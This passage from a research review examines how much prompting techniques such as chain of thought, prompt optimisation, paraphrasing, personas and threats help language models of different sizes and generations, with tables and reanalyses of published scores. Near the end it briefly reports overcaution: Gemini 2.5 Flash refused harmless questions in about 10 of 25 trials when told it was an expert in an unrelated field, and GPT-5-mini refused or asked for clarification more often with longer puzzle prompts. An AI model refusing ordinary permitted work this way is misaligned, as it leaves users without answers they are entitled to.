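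Two OpenAI models in the same study show how much training can matter. Wang and colleagues describe both code-davinci-001 and code-davinci-002 as GPT-3 models with 175 billion parameters. On GSM8K, voting raised the older model's accuracy from 14.6% to 23.4% and the newer one's from 60.1% to 78.0%. The newer model gained about twice as many points despite being the same size. It was right more often before voting, so a larger gain is consistent with the voting calculation.

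### Longer worked examples

If capable models can follow longer reasoning, they should also benefit from more demanding examples. In *Complexity-Based Prompting for Multi-Step Reasoning*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2022) replaced the usual hand-written examples, which averaged 3.4 steps, with GSM8K problems whose solutions averaged 9.0 steps. This raised accuracy on GSM8K from 61.0% to 66.6% for Codex, an OpenAI model for programming, and from 48.1% to 55.4% for text-davinci-002.

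Their most striking result was on MathQA, another set of maths problems, where Codex's score rose from 29.3% to 47.3%. Only 6.8 of those 18 points came from choosing long examples. The hand-written examples behind the 29.3% score came from outside MathQA, and replacing them with random examples from MathQA already raised the score to 40.5%.

Fu and colleagues then tried long examples on two smaller models and concluded that only large models benefit. On MultiArith, the 6.7-billion-parameter text-curie-001 went from 3.8% to 3.3%, and Google's 11-billion-parameter Flan-T5 went from 51.5% to 51.3%. The first result is uninformative because text-curie-001 solved almost none of the problems either way. Flan-T5's score could easily have risen or fallen, but it barely changed. However, the large models also gained little on this test. Text-davinci-002 gained 3.4 points, and Codex, which was already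 at 95.8%, gained nothing. GSM8K gives a better comparison, with gains of 1.5 points for Flan-T5 and 5.6 and 7.3 for the two large models.

### GPT-4 and five other models

Results for GPT-4 seemed to add further support. In *An automatically discovered chain-of-thought prompt generalizes to novel models and datasets*, Hebenstreit, Praas and colleagues (2023) tested six models on 198 multiple-choice questions from commonsense, science and medical tests, comparing direct questions with nine prompts that asked for reasoning in different ways. According to their abstract, GPT-4 benefited most from these prompts.

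The scores are less clear. With the "step by step way" sentence that the automatic search found, GPT-4 rose from 81% to 89% and Cohere's Command-XL, the weakest of the six, rose from 47% to 55%. Two older OpenAI models gained 5 and 6 points, GPT-3.5-turbo gained nothing, and Flan-T5 lost 4. With each model's best prompt instead, Command-XL gains 11 points and GPT-4 still gains 8. GPT-4's gain is larger in log-odds, but there are too few questions to rely on either ordering. Each score is uncertain by about 5 to 7 points either way, and picking the best of nine prompts on the test questions themselves adds some luck.

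*A comparison of chain-of-thought reasoning strategies across datasets and models* (Hebenstreit et al., 2024), the published version of the study, keeps the statement about GPT-4 in its abstract, but its discussion concludes that the improvement "does not strongly correlate with the model's size", because GPT-4 and the smaller Command-XL benefited most. It also notes that some of the tests were too easy for large models and the medical ones too hard for small models, whatever the prompt. The study therefore shows that a strong model could still gain from being asked to reason in 2023, but it's poor evidence that strong models gained more than weaker ones.

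### Later support from automated judges

More recent evidence comes from models that grade other models' answers. In *Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems*, Biskupski and Kleber (2026) tested 37 models on 534 items that a person had labelled. The models judged, for example, whether an answer encouraged harm or matched a reference. The five prompts ranged from a basic instruction to ones with detailed criteria or a request for chain of thought.

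Twelve models did well enough to go on to a full comparison of three prompts. Those with at least 32 billion parameters scored highest with the more complex prompts, especially chain of thought, while most of the smaller ones did better with simpler prompts. GPT-4o with chain of thought scored highest overall. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, the 14-billion-parameter version also did best with chain of thought, so the shift to more complex prompts in this family seems to come between 7 and 14 billion parameters, far below the 100 billion of the early studies.

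Gemini 1.5 Pro, the higher of two Google product tiers, was also an exception and did better with the simpler prompts. Some of the smaller models' trouble was again due to format. On one set of items, when models with up to 32 billion parameters were asked for chain of thought, only 74% to 85% of their replies gave a verdict in a readable form. Biskupski and Kleber also did not test whether the gains differ between models, so the study supports a general tendency but not a precise relationship with size.

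### Small amounts of training

Some research on training suggests that larger models have more unused reasoning ability that a prompt could draw out. *Scale-Dependent Elicitation of Reasoning in LLMs*, a NeurIPS 2025 workshop paper, describes training three sizes of Qwen2.5 on just 29 examples of reasoning written by DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model. The 32-billion-parameter version became substantially better at reasoning, while the 1.5-billion and 7-billion versions improved only slightly or got worse.

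In the workshop paper, the 32-billion-parameter model still improved substantially when only a tiny add-on was trained, with 0.03% as many adjustable parameters. This experiment tested the objection that a larger model can learn more from the same examples because it has more parameters to adjust. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (Ward, Riechers and Shai, 2025) found that such add-ons can produce most of a reasoning model's new abilities. If so little training is enough, the model probably already had the ability in some form.

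But this is training, not prompting, and 29 examples in a prompt might not have the same effect. The results may also be specific to Qwen2.5. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) also finds that larger models can learn to reason from smaller changes, but that Qwen2.5 responds to very small changes much better than Meta's Llama 3. Its experiments cover only mathematical reasoning.

### How much of the pattern is due to size

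The early studies compared few model sizes. PaLM came in three, each about eight times as large as the one before, so its GSM8K results are compatible with a turning point anywhere between 8 and 62 billion parameters. LaMDA has a similar gap between 8 and 68 billion. A threshold such as 100 billion therefore reflects which model sizes were available more than a general law.

The gain from chain-of-thought examples also varies as much between model families as within them. On GSM8K, the examples added 20.3 points for PaLM 62B but only 7.8 for LaMDA 137B, which has more than twice as many parameters. The 175-billion-parameter text-davinci-002 gained 31.3 points.

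Most of these models had little or no training in following instructions, and few small ones had learned to write out their reasoning. Training can make up for much of a small model's disadvantage in size. In Fu and colleagues' experiments, Flan-T5, which had instruction training, scored 19.5% on GSM8K, while LaMDA 137B scored 14.3% with nearly the same chain-of-thought prompt. Familiarity with the test material may have helped Flan-T5, since Hebenstreit et al. point out that it had trained on two of their six test sets. Still, small models from 2022 are a poor guide to today's small models, and many newer models reason without being asked, which removes much of the gain from asking for step-by-step reasoning.

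The measured gain also depends on how close a model's score is to the test's floor or ceiling. GSM8K was so hard for the small models that their scores had almost no room to fall and little chance of rising. The pattern looks different on other tests, as the table shows with the points PaLM gained from chain of thought in the experiments by Wei and colleagues.

| Test | PaLM 8B | PaLM 62B | PaLM 540B |
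|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | −0.8 | +20.3 | +39.0 |
| MultiArith | +11.6 | +66.4 | +52.5 |
| StrategyQA | −2.1 | +5.0 | +9.2 |
| Plausibility of sports sentences | +20.1 | +21.5 | +14.9 |
| CommonsenseQA | +5.1 | +2.7 | +1.8 |

Even the 8-billion-parameter model gained 20 points on the sports test, where judging whether a sentence about an athlete is plausible takes only a step or two of reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, larger models gained less. Across the study's ten maths and commonsense benchmarks with results for every size of PaLM, the 540-billion model gained the most points on six, the 62-billion model on three, and the 8-billion model on one.

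Measuring the gain from chain of thought in log-odds removes some of the ceiling effect, but the gain still doesn't rise steadily with model size. At 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters, it was 1.5, 3.6 and 3.2 on MultiArith, and 0.9, 1.7 and 1.6 on the sports test. On both tests it grew a lot from 8 to 62 billion but didn't clearly change from 62 to 540 billion. On GSM8K, the hardest of the maths tests for these models, the gain was still growing at 540 billion. The point at which the gain stops growing seems to depend on how hard the problems are for the model, and a model can get past that point through better training as well as through size.

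## Evidence that larger models gain less from reworded and optimised instructions

The early studies that found bigger gains in bigger models compared a plain question with a prompt that added worked examples or a request for reasoning. Many later studies change only the wording of the instruction, and several of them report that smaller models gain more. The underlying scores support this claim less firmly than the headline figures do, because some of the differences depend on the unit used to measure the gain, and others on a single test or a single model.

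### How prompt optimisation works

Sadjoli, Siefken and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization before Evaluation*, write a prompt as

P(x) = I + E + x,

where I is the instruction, E is any solved examples and x is the question. An optimiser changes I, E or both, and leaves the model's parameters alone. It looks for the prompt with the highest average mark on n practice questions:

P* = argmax over P of (1/n) Σᵢ J(M(P(xᵢ)), yᵢ).

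Here M(P(xᵢ)) is the model's reply to question i, yᵢ is the correct answer, and J is the score, usually 1 or 0. Trying every possible text is impossible, so the program proposes, scores and revises variants in rounds. The best variant is then tested on the held-out questions.

Optimisers differ mainly in how they propose variants. EvoPrompt combines existing prompts and mutates the results. In an invented example, it might cross "Identify the category of the text" with "Read the news article and choose a topic" to get "Read the news article and identify its category", then change "identify" to "determine". ProTeGi has a language model criticise the current prompt and then rewrite it to address the criticism. BPO rewrites the prompt using a small model trained for the task on human feedback.

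Other optimisers concentrate on the examples. Bootstrap few-shot with random search (BFRS) runs the model on practice questions, keeps the correct replies, and tries random sets of them as worked examples. MIPROv2 also has a language model draft new instructions, and uses the scores so far to choose which combination of instruction and examples to try next.

Luck can raise the best prompt's score in the search by several points. Suppose ten prompts each have a true accuracy of 70%, and the program tries each on 100 practice questions. If their luck is independent, the best of the ten will score about 77% on those questions but only about 70% on new ones.

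### Three optimisers and a 671-billion-parameter model

The most direct study of size is *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Black-Box Prompt Optimization* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2025). It tested the prompt optimisers EvoPrompt, ProTeGi and BPO on two large models, DeepSeek V3 (671 billion parameters) and Gemini 2.0 Flash. The tasks included rating the sentiment of film reviews on a five-step scale (SST-5), identifying the topic of news items (AG's News), summarising chats (SAMSum) and simplifying sentences (ASSET). Scores on the last two measure agreement with human-written texts.

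| Model and optimiser | SST-5 | AG's News | SAMSum | ASSET |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3, EvoPrompt | 56.0 → 56.6 | 83.6 → 84.8 | 34.4 → 35.4 | 45.3 → 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V3, ProTeGi | 56.0 → 56.4 | 84.0 → 85.8 | 33.9 → 33.7 | 46.4 → 46.9 |
| DeepSeek V3, BPO | 56.0 → 56.4 | 84.6 → 83.8 | 33.9 → 34.1 | 45.3 → 45.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, EvoPrompt | 56.4 → 56.8 | 82.4 → 85.4 | 37.2 → 38.5 | 45.4 → 47.6 |
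| Gemini 2.0 Flash, ProTeGi | 55.6 → 56.2 | 82.5 → 83.5 | 37.2 → 37.6 | 44.6 → 46.0 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, BPO | 57.6 → 58.2 | 82.8 → 82.2 | 37.2 → 36.9 | 44.2 → 44.4 |

The largest of the 24 changes is a gain of 3 points, and four are losses. On SST-5, Gemini's starting score varies by 2 points between optimisers' runs, which is more than any optimiser added.

To see whether size was the reason, Zhou and colleagues ran EvoPrompt alone on four sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. On SST-5, the improvement fell from 12% for the 7-billion-parameter model to 5.9% for the 72-billion-parameter model, and to 1.1% for DeepSeek V3. They report comparable trends on the other datasets and call the pattern an inverse scaling law.

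These percentages are relative increases. DeepSeek's 1.1% is a rise from 56.0 to 56.6, or three more correct answers out of 500. Relative figures exaggerate a small model's gain when it starts from a low score, but that alone would not produce a drop from 12% to 5.9%. If the 7-billion-parameter model started at 45% and the 72-billion-parameter one at 55%, the gains would still be 5.4 and 3.2 points. Chance is a more serious concern because, with 500 questions, each score has a standard error of about 2.2 points, so one dataset can't establish a difference of 2 points between two gains. The similar trends elsewhere make chance a less likely explanation for the whole pattern.

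DeepSeek V3 also comes from a different company than Qwen, so the last drop in gains could reflect other differences between the models as well as size. The study did not include any reasoning models.

EvoPrompt made modest edits to its starting prompts. For AG's News, it started from "Identify the category of the text", followed by a list of topics. For the smallest Qwen, it arrived at an instruction to identify the main topic of "the news article" and classify it under one of the four headings. Neither prompt includes a solved example or an instruction to reason. The result is therefore about rewording, and is little evidence of whether a large model would gain from a prompt that changes how it works on the problem.

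### Six models on seven benchmarks

Aali and colleagues cast the net wider. The revised version of their study covers six models and seven benchmarks, three of them general (MMLU-Pro, GPQA and GSM8K) and four medical. Each model faced five kinds of prompt:

- HELM's fixed zero-shot prompt, which is the default.
- The same instruction in a structured template that names the input and output fields.
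- That template with an extra field for reasoning before the answer.
- The reasoning template plus worked examples chosen by BFRS.
- The reasoning template plus instructions and examples chosen by MIPROv2.

The table shows how much each model's average score rose from the default prompt to its best prompt, and what share of its errors that removed.

| Model | Gain in points | Errors removed |
|---|---|---|
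| Qwen3 4B | 12.6 | about 24% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.0 | about 16% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5.0 | about 14% |
| GPT-4o | 4.8 | about 12% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 4.8 | about 12% |
| o3 Mini | 2.3 | about 8% |

Measuring gains as the share of errors removed tends to favour strong models, yet the 4-billion-parameter Qwen is still well ahead. Its low starting score therefore can't explain its lead, although low starting scores could explain much of the difference in *PRIME*.

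Very little of this comes from optimisation, though. The four commercial models averaged 64.5% with the default, 68.5% with the reasoning template and 68.6% with either optimiser. Letting the models reason helped, although it had made the small models of 2022 worse. Aali and colleagues note that optimisation can add more for smaller open models.

They also isolated the effect of reasoning by comparing matched prompts with and without it on MedCalc-Bench, where the model calculates a medical value from a patient's notes. Reasoning raised Qwen3 4B from 8.7% to 21.7% and GPT-4o from 19.9% to 26.8%. The smaller model gained more on every measure, including log-odds (1.07 against 0.39). A current model with 4 billion parameters can evidently carry out chains of steps that models twice its size could not in 2022.

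The order of the models changed on five of the seven benchmarks when each model had its best prompt. Some changes were large. On GSM8K, GPT-4o scored 81.1% and Gemini 2.0 Flash 84.0% with the default prompt, but with their best prompts GPT-4o led by 90.7% to 84.2%. On MedCalc-Bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet went from 13 points behind o3 Mini to level with it. Other changes may be noise. On MMLU-Pro, o3 Mini went from 0.8 points ahead of Claude to 2.2 points behind, but each of those scores is uncertain by 2.5 to 3 points. Six models make 15 pairs per benchmark, so a few close pairs would swap places even if the prompt made no difference.

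The six models provide only weak evidence about the effect of size. They come from five companies, and no model was tested in more than one size. Only Qwen3 4B and Llama 3.3 70B have published parameter counts, and they differ in much besides scale. o3 Mini gained the least, possibly because it is a reasoning model rather than because of its size. Aali and colleagues call for tests on more model families and sizes.

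Optimising instructions can also change the order of models without any clear relation to size. Sadjoli and colleagues optimised instructions separately for five models on eight tasks and compared the rankings before and after using Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average was 0.23, which means that about four of the ten pairs of models changed order. On GSM8K, an open model with 8 billion parameters rose to first place, ahead of one with 123 billion. But they ran each optimisation only once and had to keep the models' names confidential, so it is hard to check how much of the reordering would recur.

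### Paraphrases

Rewording instructions affects performance even when the aim isn't to improve them. In *Paraphrase Types Elicit Prompt Engineering Capabilities*, Wahle, Ruas and colleagues (2024) had a model rewrite the instructions for each of 120 tasks in 26 ways, such as swapping a word, changing a modal verb or rearranging the syntax. They then tested five open models on every version. The most helpful family of changes produced a median gain of 5.5% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and 2.8% for the 70-billion-parameter version.

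Their average scores before any rewording were 0.58 and 0.65. These scores are close enough that the smaller model gains more whether the percentages are points or relative increases. Because the two models belong to the same family, this is some of the better evidence that size reduces the benefit of rewording.

The other three models make the pattern less clear. Gemma 7B gained up to 13.4%, Mixtral (47 billion parameters) up to 6.7%, and Command R+, the largest at 104 billion, up to 6.3%. Command R+ gained more than a Llama model less than a tenth its size. These gains also assume that the user knew in advance which kind of rewording would work. Picking the best of several results favours models whose scores vary a lot, and Command R+ was the most sensitive of the five to rewording.

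### Arguing every side

In *Let's Argue Both Sides*, Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy (2024) had models write arguments for and against each possible answer, then choose the answer with the strongest case. Across nine tasks, this beat a plain zero-shot prompt by an average of 4.66 points for three models below 7 billion parameters, 4.94 points for four medium-sized models, and 0.45 points for two large models.

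The large group consists of Llama 3 70B and Cohere's Aya 35B. Averaging the published scores task by task gives a gain of 4.3 points for Llama 3 70B, close to the 5.0 for Llama 3 8B. The group's figure is so low because Aya did worse with the arguments than without them.

The small models' gains also have a narrow source, the gender-bias test DiFair. On it, Gemma 2B scored 0% with the plain prompt and 55% with the arguments, and Phi-3 went from 6% to 52%. Scores that close to zero suggest that the default prompt failed altogether. Without DiFair, the three small models lose 0.8 points on average. In the Llama pair, the larger model gains more, with 4.7 points for the 70-billion-parameter model and 1.1 for the 8-billion one. The study is better evidence that a bad default prompt can dominate an average than that small models benefit more from arguments.

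Eskandari Miandoab and Sarathy offer two explanations for the pattern they report. Large models may reach the right answer without help, so extra probing adds nothing. Alternatively, they may produce such convincing arguments for wrong answers that they end up choosing them, whereas a small model's arguments for wrong answers are weak and easy to reject. The second explanation would apply only to this technique, not to rewording in general.

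### Instructions written by another model

*Strategy-Induct* separates how well a model responds to a good instruction from how well it can write one, which most studies of optimisation mix together. A model sees three example questions without answers, writes a strategy for each, and condenses the strategies into one instruction for the whole task. Any other model can then use that instruction.

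The paper reports that, on 23 reasoning tasks, instructions written by GPT-4o added 7.88 points for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, 5.33 for the 70-billion version and 3.95 for the 405-billion version. The baseline was a short task description with a request to think step by step. The paper concludes that smaller models benefit more from detailed prompts because they rely more on explicit guidance. The middle columns below are calculated from the published scores.

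| Llama 3.1 | Baseline | Gain with GPT-4o's instructions | Errors removed | Log-odds | Gain with its own instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 62.03% | 7.88 | 20.8% | 0.35 | 3.30 |
| 70B | 82.09% | 5.33 | 29.8% | 0.42 | 6.90 |
| 405B | 85.04% | 3.95 | 26.4% | 0.35 | 3.48 |

The smallest and largest models gain the same amount in log-odds. The gain in points shrinks with model size about as much as we would expect if the instruction helped all three models equally and the larger ones had less room to improve.

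When each model wrote its own instructions, the 70-billion-parameter version gained the most. The paper finds that small models tend to write poor instructions, some of which made other models perform worse. Having each model improve its own prompt therefore puts small models at a disadvantage, regardless of how well they respond to good prompts.

Within this one study and model family, the larger models gained more, less or about the same depending on the task. On a cipher that shifts every letter by a fixed number of places, the models' own instructions added 1.8 points at 8 billion parameters, 19.8 at 70 billion and 17.3 at 405 billion. The smallest model could barely do the task (0.8% before, 2.6% after). On a third set of tasks, the gains were 3.6, 3.0 and 0.3 points.

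### Strong models that still gain

More recent optimisers have found sizeable improvements in strong models. The optimiser in *GFlowPO* (2026) raised GPT-4.1's average from 71.2% to 77.5% on six reasoning and language tasks where the model had room to improve. GEPA, which revises prompts in response to written feedback on their failures, reached 76.8%. GFlowPO's gain of 6.3 points removed 22% of the errors, close to the share that the best prompt removed for Qwen3 4B on Aali and colleagues' benchmarks. The gain is larger than it would be on an average benchmark because the tasks were chosen for their headroom, but it still shows that a very capable model doesn't necessarily perform at its best with a plain instruction.

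*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* covers eight models, most of them newer. Here are their default scores and the highest average that any of six optimisers reached.

| Model | Default | Best optimiser | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 5.84% | 5.90% | 0.06 |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.27% | 9.30% | 2.03 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.47% | 10.44% | 1.97 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.63% | 12.28% | 0.65 |
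| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.49% | 16.28% | 1.79 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.30% | 33.87% | 7.57 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.72% | 31.72% | 0 |
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 31.90% | 32.74% | 0.84 |

The weakest model gained almost nothing, one of the stronger models gained by far the most, and the two strongest gained little or nothing, so the gains did not consistently rise or fall with model strength. The two strongest models wrote far longer replies than the others, over 1,500 tokens per move compared with about 14 for Flash Lite (a token is a word or part of one), so they were probably already reasoning at length under the default prompt.

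### Do larger models infer what a vague instruction means?

The usual explanation for smaller gains in larger models is that a capable model can work out what a vague instruction means. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the words "news article" helped the small Qwen models with AG's News, while the larger ones understood the task well enough without them. The prompts fit this explanation, since EvoPrompt put "news article" into the instructions for all four sizes and the larger models made less use of it. But nobody tested adding or removing only those two words, and the rest of the wording differed between models.

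A proper test would vary only the amount of detail in the prompt. Zi, Menon and Guha (2025) come close to this in *More Than a Score*. They wrote a very detailed prompt for each programming problem, then cut it down in stages until only the name and inputs of the required function remained. They gave the resulting 41 versions of each problem to Qwen models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and Llama models with 1 to 70 billion.

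Larger models needed less detail to reach a given score. The 14-billion-parameter Qwen solved 28% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, even with the description removed entirely, presumably by guessing the task from the function's name. With a 50-word summary, it solved 80%.

Detailed prompts did not let small models catch up, though, which suggests that large models' advantage is not only that they fill in gaps. The table shows how the smallest and largest Qwen models did on two sets of harder scientific programming problems, first with the original prompts and then with four-fifths of the paragraphs of the detailed prompts.

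| Problems | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 14B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary code, original prompt | 51.7% | 80.0% | 28.3 |
| Ordinary code, detailed prompt | 63.7% | 93.3% | 29.6 |
| Parallel code, original prompt | 30.0% | 66.7% | 36.7 |
| Parallel code, detailed prompt | 42.9% | 76.7% | 33.8 |

Both models gained 10 to 13 points from the extra detail, and the gap between them hardly changed. However, Zi and colleagues checked their detailed prompts on the 14-billion-parameter model and rewrote those it couldn't solve, which may have tuned the prompts to that model. They also drew the detail from a worked solution, so the prompts explained how to write the program as well as what it should do. A small model may understand such directions but be unable to carry them out.

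No model can infer everything a prompt leaves out. *What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) tested 60 plausible requirements across three tasks. Models often met requirements the prompt had left out, but they did so inconsistently, and this behaviour was more likely to get worse when a model was updated. Listing every requirement in one prompt did not solve the problem, because long lists of instructions lowered performance.

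Some instructions also contain information that even a strong model would not infer, such as the conventions an answer key follows. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) studies grammar correction where the model should change as little as possible and is penalised for fluent rewrites. A prompt optimised for Claude Sonnet 4.6 raised a Gemini model's score from 55.2 to 58.2 out of 100. Qwen3-8B gained only 1.5 points from a prompt optimised for it, and a prompt optimised for Gemini cut its score from 50.7 to 23.6, mostly because the model stopped finding errors.

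## Models trained to reason, and prompts that stop helping

The sentence "Let's think step by step" helped the models of 2022 because they would otherwise have answered almost immediately. Developers train reasoning models on large numbers of problems with checkable answers, adjusting the parameters so that chains of thought ending in right answers become more likely. Eventually the model reasons even when the prompt contains only the question. Its default score then includes most of what a chain-of-thought prompt used to add, so the gain from prompting shrinks.

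If a chain-of-thought prompt adds little or nothing to a reasoning model's maths score, the most likely explanation is that the model was already reasoning, not that it no longer needs to. A language model can do only a limited number of calculations in sequence before it writes its next word, so on a problem with many dependent steps it has to write down intermediate results and read them back. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested two sizes of Qwen 2.5 and the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 on GSM8K and MATH, a harder set of maths problems. Scores were 54 to 68 points higher with reasoning than when the models had to answer at once. The more steps a problem took, the worse the models did without reasoning, while their scores with it hardly changed.

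### The same prompts with reasoning off and on

Ku (2026), in *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, gave eight reasoning models 1,037 questions from past papers of the LSAT, the American law school admission test. One prompt only asked for the answer, another described an expert instructor and a method for eliminating wrong options, and a third told the model to reply with a single letter. With these prompts, in that order, GPT-5 scored 98.8%, 98.6% and 98.6%, and Claude Opus 4 scored 97.9%, 98.0% and 97.8%. The single-letter prompt would have stopped an older model from reasoning, but GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 reason in a separate phase before they reply. When Ku switched that phase off, GPT-5 fell to 95.5% and Claude to 95.4%, so reasoning had removed about three-quarters of GPT-5's errors and just over half of Claude's.

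Scores that close to 100% leave little room for a prompt to improve them. But the prompt's wording also made no significant difference to two small models that were trained on DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought and scored between 56% and 64%.

Ku also tried self-consistency, using a vote over five answers per question. Voting added 1.7 points for GPT-5 and 3.9 and 4.9 for the two small models, whereas in 2022 the largest model gained the most points on GSM8K. In log-odds, GPT-5 still gained the most (about 1.0, against 0.2 for each small model). However, its single answers scored 97.3% here, compared with 98.8% in the prompt experiment, so part of its gain may come from a baseline that was low by chance.

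Preet, Lin and Patel (2026), in *ReasonLab*, ran a broader test of eight prompting techniques on ten sets of multiple-choice questions. Their default prompt asked for only the letter of the answer. On eight models that ran without a reasoning mode, a step-by-step instruction raised the average score from 48.3% to 52.7%. Four other, more elaborate requests for reasoning did about equally well. On four models with reasoning enabled, the step-by-step instruction barely changed the average, which went from 70.8% to 70.7%. The higher starting score can't explain the difference, because the same shift in log-odds would have raised that score by about 3.5 points. However, the two groups contain different models, so some other difference between them could contribute.

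Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, avoided that problem by testing the same seven models both ways. They sent each model the whole prompt twice. A model processes text from left to right, so it reads the start of a prompt before the rest, and a second copy lets it reread the start with the whole prompt in view. When the models were told not to reason, repetition significantly improved results in 47 of 70 combinations of model and test, and significantly worsened none. One model's accuracy at finding the 25th name in a list rose from 21.3% to 97.3%.

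When Leviathan and colleagues instead told the models to think step by step, repeating the prompt won only 5 of 28 comparisons and lost one. Their explanation is that reasoning often begins by restating the question, which makes the second copy redundant. The two counts are hard to compare exactly because this set of tests was smaller, but the benefit of repetition clearly depends on whether the models are also told to reason. Testing only with reasoning would make repetition look nearly worthless, even though it often helps without it.

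### Reasoning models that skip the reasoning

Some reasoning models still gain a great deal from chain-of-thought prompts. In *Innate Reasoning is Not Enough*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested seven open reasoning models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters on six maths tests. Chain-of-thought prompts raised accuracy in 72% of cases. The 32-billion-parameter model scored 42.3% on MATH when given only the problem, 75.6% with "Let's think step by step", and 79.0% with worked examples.

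The bare prompt was a poor baseline. Many replies to it contained fewer than 30 tokens of thinking, so the models often didn't use their training to reason. At other times they reasoned too much. On AIME 2024, a set of 30 competition problems, the 32-billion-parameter model interrupted itself with remarks such as "Wait" an average of 414 times per problem. Worked examples reduced that average to fewer than three and raised the model's score from three problems to 13.

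Two of these models are the small ones that were insensitive to wording in Ku's experiment. On GSM8K, the 7-billion-parameter model's score rose from 35.7% to 69.6% when Ge and colleagues added the step-by-step sentence. Reasoning training therefore removes the gain from this sentence only when the default prompt triggers the reasoning.

### Wharton's repeated trials

Researchers at the Wharton School published a series called Prompting Science Reports in 2025. They asked each question many times under each prompt, which helps separate the effect of the wording from chance. Their main test was GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 PhD-level science questions.

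In *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini every question 100 times per prompt. Replacing "Please answer" with "I order you to answer" changed GPT-4o's accuracy on individual questions by up to 60 percentage points in either direction. Chance can't explain changes that large over 100 trials, but they balanced out over the whole test. Removing the instruction on how to format the answer did lower the overall score.

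*I'll pay you or I'll kill you — but will you care?* (Meincke, Mollick and colleagues, 2025) tested threats and offers of tips on five models, with 25 trials per question. Neither had a meaningful overall effect. The main exception was a story about a mother's cancer treatment, which raised Gemini 2.0 Flash's score by nearly 10 points on 100 engineering questions. A fake email about shutting the model down lowered the scores of two Gemini models on the same questions because the models responded to the email instead of the question.

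Expert personas did little better. In *Playing Pretend*, Basil, Shapiro and colleagues (2025) tested lines such as "You are a world-class expert in physics" on six models, again 25 times per question. No expert persona reliably raised any model's score on GPQA. On 300 questions from MMLU-Pro, Gemini 2.0 Flash gained up to about 9 points, and the other five models did not improve significantly. When told it was an expert in an unrelated field, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused to answer in about 10 of every 25 trials.

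These results are weaker evidence about reasoning training than they might seem. On GPQA, personas helped the non-reasoning model GPT-4o no more than they helped the reasoning model o4-mini. Personas add neither information nor reasoning steps, so they may never have helped much on tests like these.

### The Prompting Inversion

*You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* makes a stronger claim, that a prompt can help one generation of models and hurt the next, which it calls the Prompting Inversion. Its prompt tells the model that it is "a pure mathematical reasoning engine" and must use only the numbers and relationships in the problem, without applying common sense. These are the scores on GSM8K.

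| Model and number of questions | Question only | Step by step | Constrained prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, 100 | 86% | 91% | 93% |
| GPT-4o, 100 | 88% | 93% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 100 | 97% | 99% | 97% |
| GPT-5, 1,317 | 94.00% | 96.36% | 94.00% |

The constraints stopped GPT-4o from overthinking some problems. In one, a host needs 0.75 gift bags per invited guest because a quarter of the guests won't come. With the step-by-step prompt, GPT-4o subtracted the absent guests a second time. GPT-5 didn't make that kind of mistake, but the constraints made it too literal. It interpreted "two times older" than a one-year-old phone as three years old, while the answer key uses two.

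The evidence for a reversal is uneven. On GPT-4o, the constrained prompt beat the step-by-step prompt by four questions out of 100, which could be luck. The step-by-step prompt's 31-question lead on GPT-5 is harder to attribute to luck. But the constrained prompt did no worse on GPT-5 than the question alone, so it stopped helping and did no overall harm.

Measured in log-odds, step-by-step prompting also helped GPT-5 about as much as it helped the two older models (0.52, compared with 0.50 and 0.59), although the gain fell from 5 points on the older models to 2.4 on GPT-5. These results all come from one benchmark that GPT-5 had nearly saturated, where a few dozen questions decide the result and errors in the answer key could matter. The inversion might look quite different on harder problems.

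There is also some doubt about which model the study tested. It identifies its GPT-5 as a preview dated October 2024, ten months before the version that Preet and colleagues used. It also reports using a temperature of 0, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, but Schepanowski and Ling (2025), in *On the Limits of Innate Planning in Large Language Models*, say that GPT-5 models accept only a temperature of 1.

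### When an advanced prompt still helps

Schepanowski and Ling found a much larger prompting gain in a reasoning model. They used the 8-puzzle, in which a player slides eight numbered tiles around a 3-by-3 grid until they are in order. Each model had one attempt at each of 50 puzzles and had to list all its moves without running code. GPT-5-Thinking solved about 8% of the puzzles when given only the rules. It solved 22% when also given three worked examples that tracked the board after each move, and 30% when the same examples demonstrated a simple search procedure.

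GPT-5-mini also started at 8%, but both advanced prompts lowered its score. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from one solved puzzle to none, and Llama 3.1 8B never solved any. GPT-5-Thinking's rise, from about four puzzles to 15, is unlikely to be chance. The losses are much weaker evidence because they are so small. GPT-5-mini solved at least one puzzle with every prompt, so it lost at most three, and Gemini lost one. But GPT-5-mini refused or asked for clarification far more often with the longer prompts, which suggests that they caused some problems.

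This result conflicts with the rule that reasoning models need only simple prompts. The search examples supplied a method, and a model that reasons by default may still choose a poor one. The benefit is smaller in programming, where *Understanding Chain-of-Thought Effectiveness in Code Generation* (2025) reports that structured prompts still add 1–2% for GPT-5. The same study found that the advantage of one chain-of-thought method fell from 8.57% on the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder to 2.13% on the 32-billion-parameter version, so the gain can shrink with model size as well as between generations.

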